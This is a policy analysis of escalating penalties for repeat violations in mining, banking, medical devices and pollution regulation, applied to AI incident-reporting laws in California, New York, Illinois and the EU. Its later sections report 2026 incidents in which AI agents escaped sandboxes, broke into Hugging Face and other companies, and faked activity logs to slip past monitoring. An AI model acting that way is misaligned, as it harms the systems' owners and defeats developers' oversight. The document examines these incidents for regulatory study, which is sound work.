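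Under the rule's text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, if inspectors find a serious violation at a mine within 90 days of a pattern notice, MSHA orders almost everyone out of the affected area until the mine corrects the violation. Each later serious violation brings another withdrawal order. A violation that would normally lead to a fine can therefore stop production.

According to the same CustomsMobile copy of the rule, the notice ends if an inspection of the entire mine finds no serious violations, or if 90 days pass after the notice without a withdrawal order. The mine's operator can request the inspection, but MSHA chooses the date and does not announce it, which makes it harder for the operator to clean up just for the visit.

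### How the pattern rule failed at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A subsidiary of Massey Energy ran the mine. Inspectors had ordered miners out of parts of it dozens of times in 2009, yet the mine had never received a notice for a pattern of violations.

At the time, MSHA warned a mine that it might have a pattern of violations and gave it a chance to improve before issuing a notice. Upper Big Branch received such a warning in December 2007 and reduced its serious violations enough to avoid the notice, but its record later worsened. When MSHA screened the country's mines again in the fall of 2009, an error in its computer program left out some of Upper Big Branch's citations. If the program had included them, the mine would have qualified for a second warning about six months before the explosion.

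The computer error was serious, but correcting it might not have prevented the disaster. It would have led only to another warning, and the mine had already improved for a few months and then relapsed. No one can know whether another warning would have led the company to fix the poor ventilation, worn equipment and accumulated coal dust that investigators said caused the explosion.

A deeper weakness of the program was that it counted only final citations toward a pattern, and a company could keep citations from becoming final for years by contesting them. By early 2010 the commission that hears such challenges had a backlog of about 16,000 cases. A mine that contested everything could therefore look better in MSHA's screening than one that accepted its citations and fixed the hazards.

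MSHA had also hardly tried to use its power. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the agency developed a screening model only after three mine disasters in early 2006 and began using it in mid-2007, about three decades after Congress passed the law. Later in 2010, the Labor Department's inspector general found that MSHA had never successfully used its pattern authority in 32 years. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the agency had a severe sanction near the top of the pyramid, but companies had no reason to expect the agency to use it.

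MSHA issued its first pattern notices in 2011. Its *Pattern of Violations* (2013) acknowledged that the existing regulation did not do enough about operators who had shown a disregard for miners' safety and health, and replaced it. The agency can now count citations that a company is still contesting. According to a 2024 decision by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, MSHA also dropped the formal warning stage, and mines can instead track their own records with an online tool that MSHA updates monthly.

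Counting contested citations stops companies from gaining time by appealing, but a mine can then receive a notice partly because of citations it later overturns. That risk seems acceptable when the consequence is a temporary withdrawal from a dangerous area, but it would be harder to accept if the consequence were permanent. The online tool lets a company see mistakes in its own record, but the company has little reason to report those in its favor. A regulator that relies on automated screening should therefore also let inspectors nominate sites. Inspectors had ordered miners out of Upper Big Branch dozens of times, so they already knew about its record without automated screening.

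### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

Regulators can also restrict a company's growth without stopping its existing business. In February 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, when it had about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorized. The bank had paid $185 million in penalties over the accounts in 2016, but other abuses had since come to light, such as charging car buyers for insurance they did not need. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had pursued growth without adequate controls, so it required the bank to fix them before growing further.

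To have the cap on its growth lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for improving its board's oversight and its risk management, get the Federal Reserve to approve them, and carry them out. It then had to pass a review by an independent third party. The original order called for that review by the end of September 2018, but the cap lasted more than seven years, until June 2025. The order's other requirements stayed in force after the Federal Reserve lifted the cap.

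The cap had some advantages over a fine. Customers could keep using the bank, and the cost to Wells Fargo rose each year as its competitors grew. Managers could not end the restriction by paying, because it lasted until they had shown that the controls worked. But the cap also limited business unrelated to the abuses. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened it so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

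### Outside supervision

A regulator that no longer trusts a company to correct itself can have outsiders check its work. The FDA often does this through a consent decree, a court order whose terms the company accepts without a trial. The company typically has to stop making or selling a product, hire an independent expert, and get the FDA's permission before it resumes. If the company breaks the terms, the court can hold it in contempt, so the FDA doesn't have to start a new case to enforce them.

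The FDA may wait years before taking this step, as it did with Medtronic's SynchroMed II, an implanted pump that delivers drugs to the fluid around the spinal cord. Between 2006 and 2013, the agency inspected the responsible plants five times and sent Medtronic three warning letters. Among other violations, inspectors found inadequate procedures for identifying, investigating and correcting problems with the pumps. Such procedures are meant to keep defects from recurring, and several warnings had not fixed them.

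The consent decree of April 2015 required Medtronic to stop making and distributing new pumps except in limited cases, such as when a doctor judged one medically necessary. Medtronic also had to hire an expert to help it write a plan for correcting the violations, and submit audit reports after the FDA let it resume. The FDA lifted the restrictions on distribution in October 2017. The exception for medical need shows why regulators hesitate to pull a product off the market. Some patients depended on the pump, and going without it could have been more dangerous for them than the defect.

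A monitor is a person or firm that checks a company's compliance over a set period and reports to a court or an agency. A judge may appoint the monitor, or the company may propose one for an agency to approve, and either way the company usually pays. Ford's consent order with NHTSA includes this kind of independent oversight. Company-paid monitors have a conflict of interest, particularly if they hope for similar work from other companies. Approval by a court or agency reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

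Court-ordered monitoring did not prevent another fatal disaster at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation, and in 2017 a judge sentenced it to five years of probation under a court-appointed monitor. In November 2018, during that probation, a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

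The judge who supervised the probation, William Alsup, added conditions in 2019 that required PG&E to clear trees from around its lines. But when the probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that the effort to rehabilitate the company had failed. He counted at least 31 wildfires that PG&E had started during those five years, and 113 deaths. Judging the monitor by this record is somewhat harsh, because the company had neglected its power lines for years before 2017, California had become drier, and a monitor can only report on a company, not run it.

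PG&E's probation ended because five years was the legal maximum, even though the judge considered the company a continuing danger. Wells Fargo's cap had no time limit and stayed in place until the company satisfied the Federal Reserve. The last column of the table shows which restrictions end when a company demonstrates improvement and which end after a set time.

| Response | Trigger | Lookback | Steps | Way back to normal |
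|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety fines | Substantially similar violation | 5 years | 5 times the basic fine, then 10 times, for large employers | Time passes |
| EU competition fines | Similar infringement | No fixed limit | Up to 100% more for each earlier one | None set; old decisions may carry less weight |
| US corporate sentencing | Similar misconduct | 5 or 10 years | 2 points or 1 point | Time passes |
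| Nuclear Action Matrix | Safety ratings of open problems | Open problems only | Five columns, from routine inspection to shutdown | Pass an inspection; in column 4, also meet commitments |
| Mining pattern notice | Pattern of serious violations | 12 months in the 2010 screening | Notice, then withdrawal orders | Clean inspection of the whole mine, or 90 days without a withdrawal order |
| Wells Fargo's growth cap | Widespread abuses and weak controls | No fixed limit | Limit on total assets | Carry out approved plans and pass an independent review |
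| Medtronic's consent decree | Violations that continued after warnings | No fixed limit | Halt to most sales, outside expert, audits | FDA agrees that the company complies |
| PG&E's monitor | Criminal conviction | – | Probation, with conditions added later | Time passes |

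## Whether rising penalties prevent repetition

Most regulators charge a company more for a repeat, but economists have found this surprisingly hard to justify. In the standard theory of law enforcement, a fine should make a company bear the harm that its violation causes. Regulators miss some violations, so the fine for those they catch has to be larger than the harm:

fine = harm ÷ chance that the regulator detects and fines the violation

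Suppose a violation causes $1 million of harm and regulators catch one in four. The fine should be $4 million, which makes the expected cost $1 million. A company will then break the rule only if it gains more than the $1 million of harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain that if every fine were set this way, a surcharge for repeat offenders would make matters worse by deterring violations that do more good than harm. A company's record would show only that it had found such violations worthwhile before.

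Many people would argue that profits from endangering others should not count as a gain to society. That is a good reason to raise fines for all violations, including the first. Charging repeat offenders more makes sense only if ordinary fines are too low and reserving the highest fines for repeat offenders works better than raising all fines.

Ordinary fines are often too low because laws cap them, some companies cannot pay, and catching violators is so expensive that a sensible regulator lets some go. It is harder to explain why the fine should depend on the company's record.

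### What a record adds

Basing fines on a company's record can strengthen deterrence, because a violation this year can also raise the fine for a violation next year. Suppose the law caps fines at $1 million and regulators catch one violation in four, so the expected fine for a violation is $250,000. The regulator cannot charge repeat offenders more than the cap, but it can charge others less. It announces that next year, companies with a clean record will pay only $600,000 for a violation. For a company that expects to break the rule in both years, a record adds $100,000 to next year's expected fine. A violation this year has a one-in-four chance of creating that record, so its expected cost rises from $250,000 to $275,000. The drawback is that next year's expected fine falls to $150,000 for a company with a clean record, which weakens deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that this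 trade is sometimes worthwhile.

A record also contains information about the offender. In a 1991 model by Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld, offenders differ in how much they gain from an offense, and the regulator cannot observe those gains. An earlier offense suggests that ordinary fines do not deter this offender, which can justify a higher fine. The result depends on how the gains vary, and in one of the model's four cases it can be best to fine repeat offenders less.

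Some offenses are accidents, and a court often cannot tell which. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1979 model, the court spares people whose records look no worse than bad luck would produce. For example, suppose a careful company has an accidental violation in 5% of years and a careless one has a violation in 30%. If a regulator imposes no penalty until the third year with a violation in a decade, it will punish about 1% of the careful companies and 62% of the careless ones. The drawback is that careless companies go unpunished for their first two violations, which is tolerable for late paperwork but not for an AI agent's attack on a hospital.

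### Closer inspection when fines have a ceiling

The economist Winston Harrington offered another explanation in 1988. He had noticed that American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators hardly ever punished them. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) gives the example of Connecticut, which issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221.

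In Harrington's model, the regulator divides companies into a relaxed group and a strict group. A company that an inspector catches breaking the rules in the relaxed group moves to the strict one. A company that passes an inspection in the strict group has a chance of moving back. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers:

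| | Relaxed group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |

Suppose complying costs 200 per period. The expected fine is only 150 even in the strict group, so a company that considers only the current period will break the rules. But if a company that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the relaxed group, complying also gives it a 45% chance each period of moving to much lighter treatment. If the company discounts costs by 10% per period, breaking the rules forever in the strict group costs it 1,500 in total. Complying there, and breaking the rules whenever it is back in the relaxed group, costs about 877. Economists call this effect leverage, because the regulator gets more compliance than its fines alone would produce.

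However, the scheme does not end repetition. This company would spend about 69% of its time in the relaxed group, breaking the rules throughout, and would comply only while in the strict group.

The model also shows why a company in the strict group needs a realistic chance of leaving it. If the chance of leaving after passing an inspection falls from 90% to 10%, complying in the strict group costs about 1,737, and the company does better to keep breaking the rules. Another version of the model adds a third group that repeat offenders can never leave. In theory, this threat can greatly reduce violations, but Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant company for a violator, every company eventually ends up in the third group.

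Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of companies for money. With a compliance cost of 200, the model predicts that players in the strict group will never break the rules when the way back to the relaxed group is easy and always break them when it is hard. The students broke them 37% of the time when it was easy and 81% when it was hard. In the relaxed group with the easy way back, they broke the rules 89% of the time. Leverage therefore works on real people, but less sharply than the theory predicts for perfectly calculating companies. The students were making quick choices about known odds, which is very different from how a company's board makes decisions.

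The model has been less successful at explaining how real factories behave. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when companies differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, studied Norway, where inspections and fines also seemed too rare to explain why serious violations were so uncommon. They found that companies committed many minor violations, which regulators treated leniently, but faced a credible threat of punishment for serious ones. On that evidence, companies were responding to ordinary penalties, which largely removes the puzzle Harrington set out to solve.

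### When the penalty should fall

Contrary to most of this literature, Winand Emons concluded in 2003 that the fine should be highest for the first offense and lower for the second. To see why, suppose a company can pay at most $100 million in total and commits two violations, each with a 50% chance of detection. The regulator has a 75% chance of detecting at least one violation and collecting the first fine, but only a 25% chance of detecting both and collecting the second. If the regulator demands the whole $100 million at the first detection, the company expects to pay $75 million. If it splits the amount equally, the company expects to pay $50 million, and if it demands the whole amount at the second detection, $25 million.

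This result assumes that both fines come out of one limited pot of money, so a higher second fine means a lower first one. A company with billions in revenue rarely faces that trade-off. A legal cap on each fine doesn't create the trade-off either, because charging the maximum for the first violation doesn't reduce the maximum for the second. But the argument could apply to a start-up with little cash, or to a large company that has set up a small one to bear its risks. Heyes cites evidence that American corporations put environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. If a regulator waits for such a subsidiary's second failure, the subsidiary may have no money left to pay a fine.

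### Estimates from air pollution law

The best evidence on escalating penalties comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can label a plant a high-priority violator for serious or repeated air pollution violations. The plant then faces more inspections and higher fines until it has resolved every outstanding violation. One Texas oil refinery received this label after a closed valve caused a leak in 2011. When it had another minor release the next year, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery lost the label in 2013 after investing twice in pollution controls.

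*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that pollution damage would be 164% higher if the EPA fined all violators alike and collected the same total in fines. It also estimates that the EPA would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damage at its current level without escalating penalties.

The working paper by Blundell and colleagues has slightly different headline figures but gives more detail. It uses records on 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. In an average quarter, inspectors visited 8% of compliant plants, 23% of ordinary violators and 40% of high-priority violators. Average fines per quarter, counting the many plants that paid nothing, were $40, $610 and $8,050 respectively.

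No regulator has stopped escalating penalties as an experiment, so the researchers simulated it. They first estimated how inspections and fines depended on a plant's status. They then assumed that each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution controls, weighing the cost against the inspections and fines it expects. From the plants' actual investments, they inferred how costly plants find investment, inspections and fines. Finally, they changed the fines in the model and recalculated what the plants would do.

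In the model, about 1.3% of plants were high-priority violators at any time when penalties escalated. Without escalation, that share rose to 30% (with a standard error of 12 percentage points), and the share of plants inspected each quarter doubled. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high-priority violators had much less effect, lowering their share to just under 1% and cutting pollution damage by less than 3%.

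The researchers also simulated fines equal to the pollution damage a violation causes, roughly following the standard formula. Average fines were about 180 times as high, and pollution damage fell by 13%. The share of ordinary violators halved, but the share of high-priority violators rose slightly. Escalation is deliberately lenient on first violations to make repeats stand out, which in this simulation meant more pollution damage but far lower fines.

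The size of these effects depends heavily on whether the model lets costs differ between plants. When it treated all plants as having the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%. Allowing costs to differ fits the plants' actual investments better, and it makes escalation more valuable because light early penalties prompt the plants with cheap remedies to act, while heavier ones prompt the rest. The simulations without escalation also removed the burden of the label, which the simpler version of the model values at about $10,900 a quarter. The 164% is therefore an estimate for higher fines and unwelcome attention together, and higher fines alone might achieve less.

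A plant that breaks pollution rules can usually buy equipment that reduces the problem, but an AI developer may not know how to stop a model from misbehaving, and a higher fine doesn't change that. Rising penalties are more likely to prevent repeated AI failures when the developer knows the remedy, such as checking network settings before a test.

### Workplaces, mines and water

Studies of other kinds of enforcement mostly test whether penalties work at all, which is easier than testing whether they should rise. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution cut statewide violations by about two-thirds over the following year. Much of the effect came from other plants, which had learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect. On this evidence, fining a repeat offender may do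 more to prevent a competitor's first offense than the offender's next one.

The evidence from workplace safety is mixed. Amelia Haviland and colleagues reported in 2012 that in Pennsylvania manufacturing, OSHA inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years. They found no such effect from inspections without penalties, or from penalties at workplaces with more than 250 employees. The result for larger workplaces suggests that fines of this size may not deter large companies.

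A 2010 study by Kilkon Ko, John Mendeloff and Wayne Gray found that when OSHA inspected the same workplace repeatedly, the number of violations dropped sharply between the first and second inspections and much more slowly after that. Later rounds of enforcement achieved less than the first, even though penalties for repeat violations are higher. Part of the reason may be that workplaces fix the easiest problems first.

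Mining is a useful test because federal inspectors visit every underground coal mine several times a year, so rare inspections cannot explain a disappointing result. For a 2004 paper, Thomas Kniesner and John Leeth estimated the effect of mine safety enforcement on injuries in more than 200 different ways. Most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, they studied enforcement in general, at a time when the Mine Safety and Health Administration had never used its power to withdraw miners from a mine with a pattern of violations. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well that threat works when mine operators believe it.

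### Penalties that teach companies to stay quiet

Rising penalties have a more serious problem where regulators depend on companies to report their own failures. If each report raises the next penalty, a company can avoid escalation by looking less hard for failures or disclosing less about them.

Polinsky and Shavell show that a small discount on the expected fine should be enough to make companies report a single violation. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, staying silent has an expected cost of $100. A $99 fine for companies that report themselves makes reporting slightly cheaper and hardly weakens deterrence.

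Escalating penalties can make silence cheaper than reporting. Suppose a record will cost the company S in higher penalties later. Reporting then costs $99 + S, because it creates the record for certain. Staying silent costs $100 + 0.1S on average, because detection would create the record only one time in ten. Silence is cheaper once S exceeds about $1.11. If S is $50, the regulator would have to cut the fine for reporting from $99 to less than $55 to make reporting cheaper, or leave reported violations off the record. The discount for self-reporting therefore has to grow as penalties escalate more steeply.

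Reporting matters most when early notice limits the damage. In Heyes's example, an oil tanker captain who faces too heavy a penalty for a spill may sail on and hope that nobody traces the oil, which delays the cleanup. Regulators can address this by keeping the penalty for hiding a violation much higher than the penalty for the violation itself, even if that means lowering the penalty for the violation.

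Companies can also make violations harder to find. In one model that Heyes discusses, more frequent inspections lead factories to invest in equipment that inspectors cannot easily check, and pollution may get worse. Fewer but more thorough inspections have the opposite effect. An AI developer could similarly delete transcripts sooner or record less of what its agents do. The estimates for air pollution cannot rule out such evasion, because Blundell and colleagues treated the plants' own reports of compliance as accurate.

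Aviation has tried to avoid the problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or license suspension. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

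Under this arrangement, the FAA generally cannot use a report to NASA against the person who wrote it, so reporting a violation does not normally add to a pilot's record. Repeat offenders still face harsher treatment, but it is based on violations that the agency establishes by other means.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, said it received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Mistakes can't have become 65 times as common, so nearly all of them must previously have gone unreported. But the law also promised confidentiality and made it an offense not to report, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. The figures also do not show whether flying became safer.

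Protecting a company from punishment is riskier than protecting a pilot, because the company may profit from the violation. The FAA has a separate program that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation, stop it immediately and fix the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. According to the FAA, it then flew those planes another 1,451 times before inspecting them. The agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty a year later, and the airline settled for $7.5 million. The FAA knew about the missed inspections from the disclosure, but someone still had to check that Southwest had grounded the planes.

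### Fixed fines and the value of speed

Even a steeply rising fine will not prevent repetition if the developer gains more than the fine by breaking the rule. A hypothetical AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could skip a safety check to release a model a month early, raising that month's revenue by 5%, or about $42 million. If 40% of this is profit, the company gains about $17 million.

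Suppose the fine is $1 million for a first violation and ten times as much for a repeat, and the regulator detects one violation in four. The expected fine is $250,000 the first time and $2.5 million the second. In both cases, the company gains more by skipping the check than it expects to lose in fines. To remove that gain, the fine would have to be about $67 million, or about $670 million for a company ten times as large.

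Regulators can tie a fine to what the violator gained instead of fixing the amount in advance. Blundell and colleagues note that the EPA calculates air pollution fines from the gravity of the violation and the plant's economic benefit from it. The benefit of releasing an AI system early is harder to estimate than the savings from not buying a filter for a factory, because nobody knows how many customers would have waited another month.

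A penalty measured in time avoids that estimate. If skipping a check lets a company release a model a month early and the regulator detects one case in four, withdrawing the model for four months would roughly cancel the expected gain, whatever the company's size. Withdrawal would also take the product away from customers who did nothing wrong, so it suits a repeated failure better than a first one.

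This reasoning assumes that a manager compared the penalty with the gain and chose to break the rule. Some failures begin that way, such as when a company restarts tests before anyone has found the cause of an escape, but others begin with a wrong setting that nobody knew about. A larger fine can also help prevent the second kind by persuading managers to pay for more checks, but only if it affects the people who decide how much to check. Heyes points out that fining a company's shareholders achieves little if they have no practical way to influence the employees responsible.

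## What AI law does about repeated incidents

From January 2027, New York and Illinois can fine a large AI developer up to three times as much for a later violation as for a first one. California, whose law took effect a year earlier, has the same maximum for every violation. The European Union can fine developers a share of their turnover. These laws will do little about repetition at first, because an incident must break a law to count as a first violation, and most incidents of 2026 fell below the states' reporting thresholds or have a disputed legal status in Europe.

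### What the three states require

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

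- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's learned parameters without authorization, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
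- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York and Illinois use the same definition. Only the last category covers events that have harmed nobody. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. They also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million.

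California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test, which prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its own conclusion. A carmaker might do that when its deadline starts only once it determines that a defect exists. All three states require notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

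| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | Does history count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Not in the text |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Yes |
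| EU AI Act | Fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not among the listed factors |

### What New York and Illinois count as a repeat

An incident does not by itself violate these laws. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also makes it a violation not to hire an independent auditor.

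The higher fine applies to repeated failures to comply with the law, which may have little to do with whether the same kind of incident keeps happening. A developer could therefore lose control of its models five times in a year, with a death each time, and owe no fine under these laws if it reported every incident on time and followed its framework. Another developer that published one document late and then missed one reporting deadline would face the maximum fine for a repeat violation.

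The penalty sections also leave out most of what makes OSHA's repeat rule workable. They do not require the later violation to resemble the first, set a lookback period, or specify whether a court must have ruled on the first violation before the second occurs. Suppose a developer fails to report four incidents and New York's attorney general sues over all four at once. If only the earliest counts as the first violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million plus three times $3 million, or $10 million. If the developer remains a first offender until a court rules against it, the maximum is $4 million.

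Each state also appears to count only violations of its own law. A developer that misses the same kind of deadline in New York and then in Illinois could count as a first offender in both states.

The fines are small in any case. Before the law took effect, New York cut both maximum fines by 90%, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours. If skipping a safety check earned it $17 million, as in the earlier example, the maximum repeat fine would be less than a fifth of that gain, even if regulators were certain to catch it.

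California's law bases the fine on the severity of the violation, so the state's attorney general could argue that a second similar violation is more severe than the first. But the $1 million maximum would still apply.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could have applied. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

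California's AI law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. One explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is that this exclusion covers the evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents were also in training at the time, not under evaluation.

Later evidence weakens the official's answer. METR's investigation, published more than two weeks after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. The state would still have to decide that this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law does not define how large an increase is material. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no breakout had clearly met the threshold in any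 of the three states as of November 30.

The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's narrow scope in a statement to Mission Local, saying the state never meant the law to cover all security incidents at AI companies. This is a fair concern, because an emergency office could do little with thousands of reports about failed escapes, but it is a weaker reason to exclude an attack by hundreds of agents on another company's production servers. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that information-sharing requirements need to improve. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, have since called for strengthening SB 53.

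When no law requires a company to report an incident, the company decides when to tell outsiders. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

### No first violation, no repeat

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after disclosing that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. California law did not require a report on either event. If a similar escape injures someone in 2027 and OpenAI reports it late, New York will treat the late report as a first violation. The 2026 incidents might help show that the company had notice of the danger, but they could not raise the maximum fine, partly because they happened before New York's law took effect.

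Reporting more incidents would not fully solve this, because the laws also treat each incident separately. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a rule for adding up related incidents. They contrast this with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms. Under its detailed rules, computer failures that are each too small to report count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months and together meet the reporting criteria.

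Gomez and colleagues built a similar rule into eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried the criteria on ten cases. One was the Grok image episode, in which the chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might rate two or three out of five for severity, which would not have triggered a response, but the images judged as a group would have. The researchers chose both the criteria and the cases, so the exercise illustrates how grouping works but does not measure how many incidents current laws miss.

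The reporting forms in all three states cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. None of the three laws requires developers to report the root cause or the corrective action, so an official who received two reports from one developer could compare the behavior but usually could not tell whether the incidents shared a cause or a failed control.

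Outsiders will know even less, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the annual summaries contain only anonymized totals. The summaries start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A researcher or a board member at one company could not use them to tell whether a particular developer was having the same incident again.

The first rule a developer breaks is most likely to be in its own framework. California's SB 53 requires the framework to cover how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks from models that circumvent oversight. If a company promises in its framework to stop a test after a containment alert and then lets the test run, it may have violated the framework even if the incident is too minor to report. The drawback is that breaking a specific promise is easier to detect than breaking a vague one. New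 York tries to counter this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one.

Illinois's audits may eventually reveal more about repeated failures than any of the fines. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain any material departures from the law's requirements and recommend improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If two consecutive reports described the same weakness, that would be direct evidence that the developer had not fixed it, even if no incident occurred between them. However, the law does not penalize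 a developer merely because an auditor rates its controls poorly. The attorney general would have to show that the weakness also violated one of the law's requirements.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, but according to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an inquiry.

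It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The breach arguably caused none of these. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding. The uncertainty may have encouraged reporting in this case, since a company that is unsure whether it must report has a reason to do so if guessing wrong could lead to a large fine.

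A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, companies that sign the code must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, and companies must keep the documents for at least five years. With two such reports, the AI Office could check whether the incidents share a cause and whether the fix promised after the first was in place before the second, but American state officials will not have that information.

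Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, roughly 100 times the highest fine for a repeat violation in New York. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine, along with any commitments the developer has made under the code. The article does not mention earlier infringements, although the EU's data protection law does. The Commission could perhaps treat repetition as part of gravity. Its competition guidelines, which raise fines for earlier infringements, do not apply to the AI Act.

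Companies may also argue that the Act does not cover incidents during testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers believe that this exemption puts the 2026 break-ins beyond the Commission's reach, according to an October article in The Next Web. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that they meant to test their models in simulations, though the Commission can reply that the agents were operating on other companies' live systems.

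The exemption is also easier to apply to some models than to others. An unreleased prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part too. If that model was already on the market in July, it was not being tested before release. The date is another problem, because the breach happened about three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines began.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and either company could win on the exemption or the definition. A decision against either company would create the first official record for comparison with later incidents.

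### Consumer protection law

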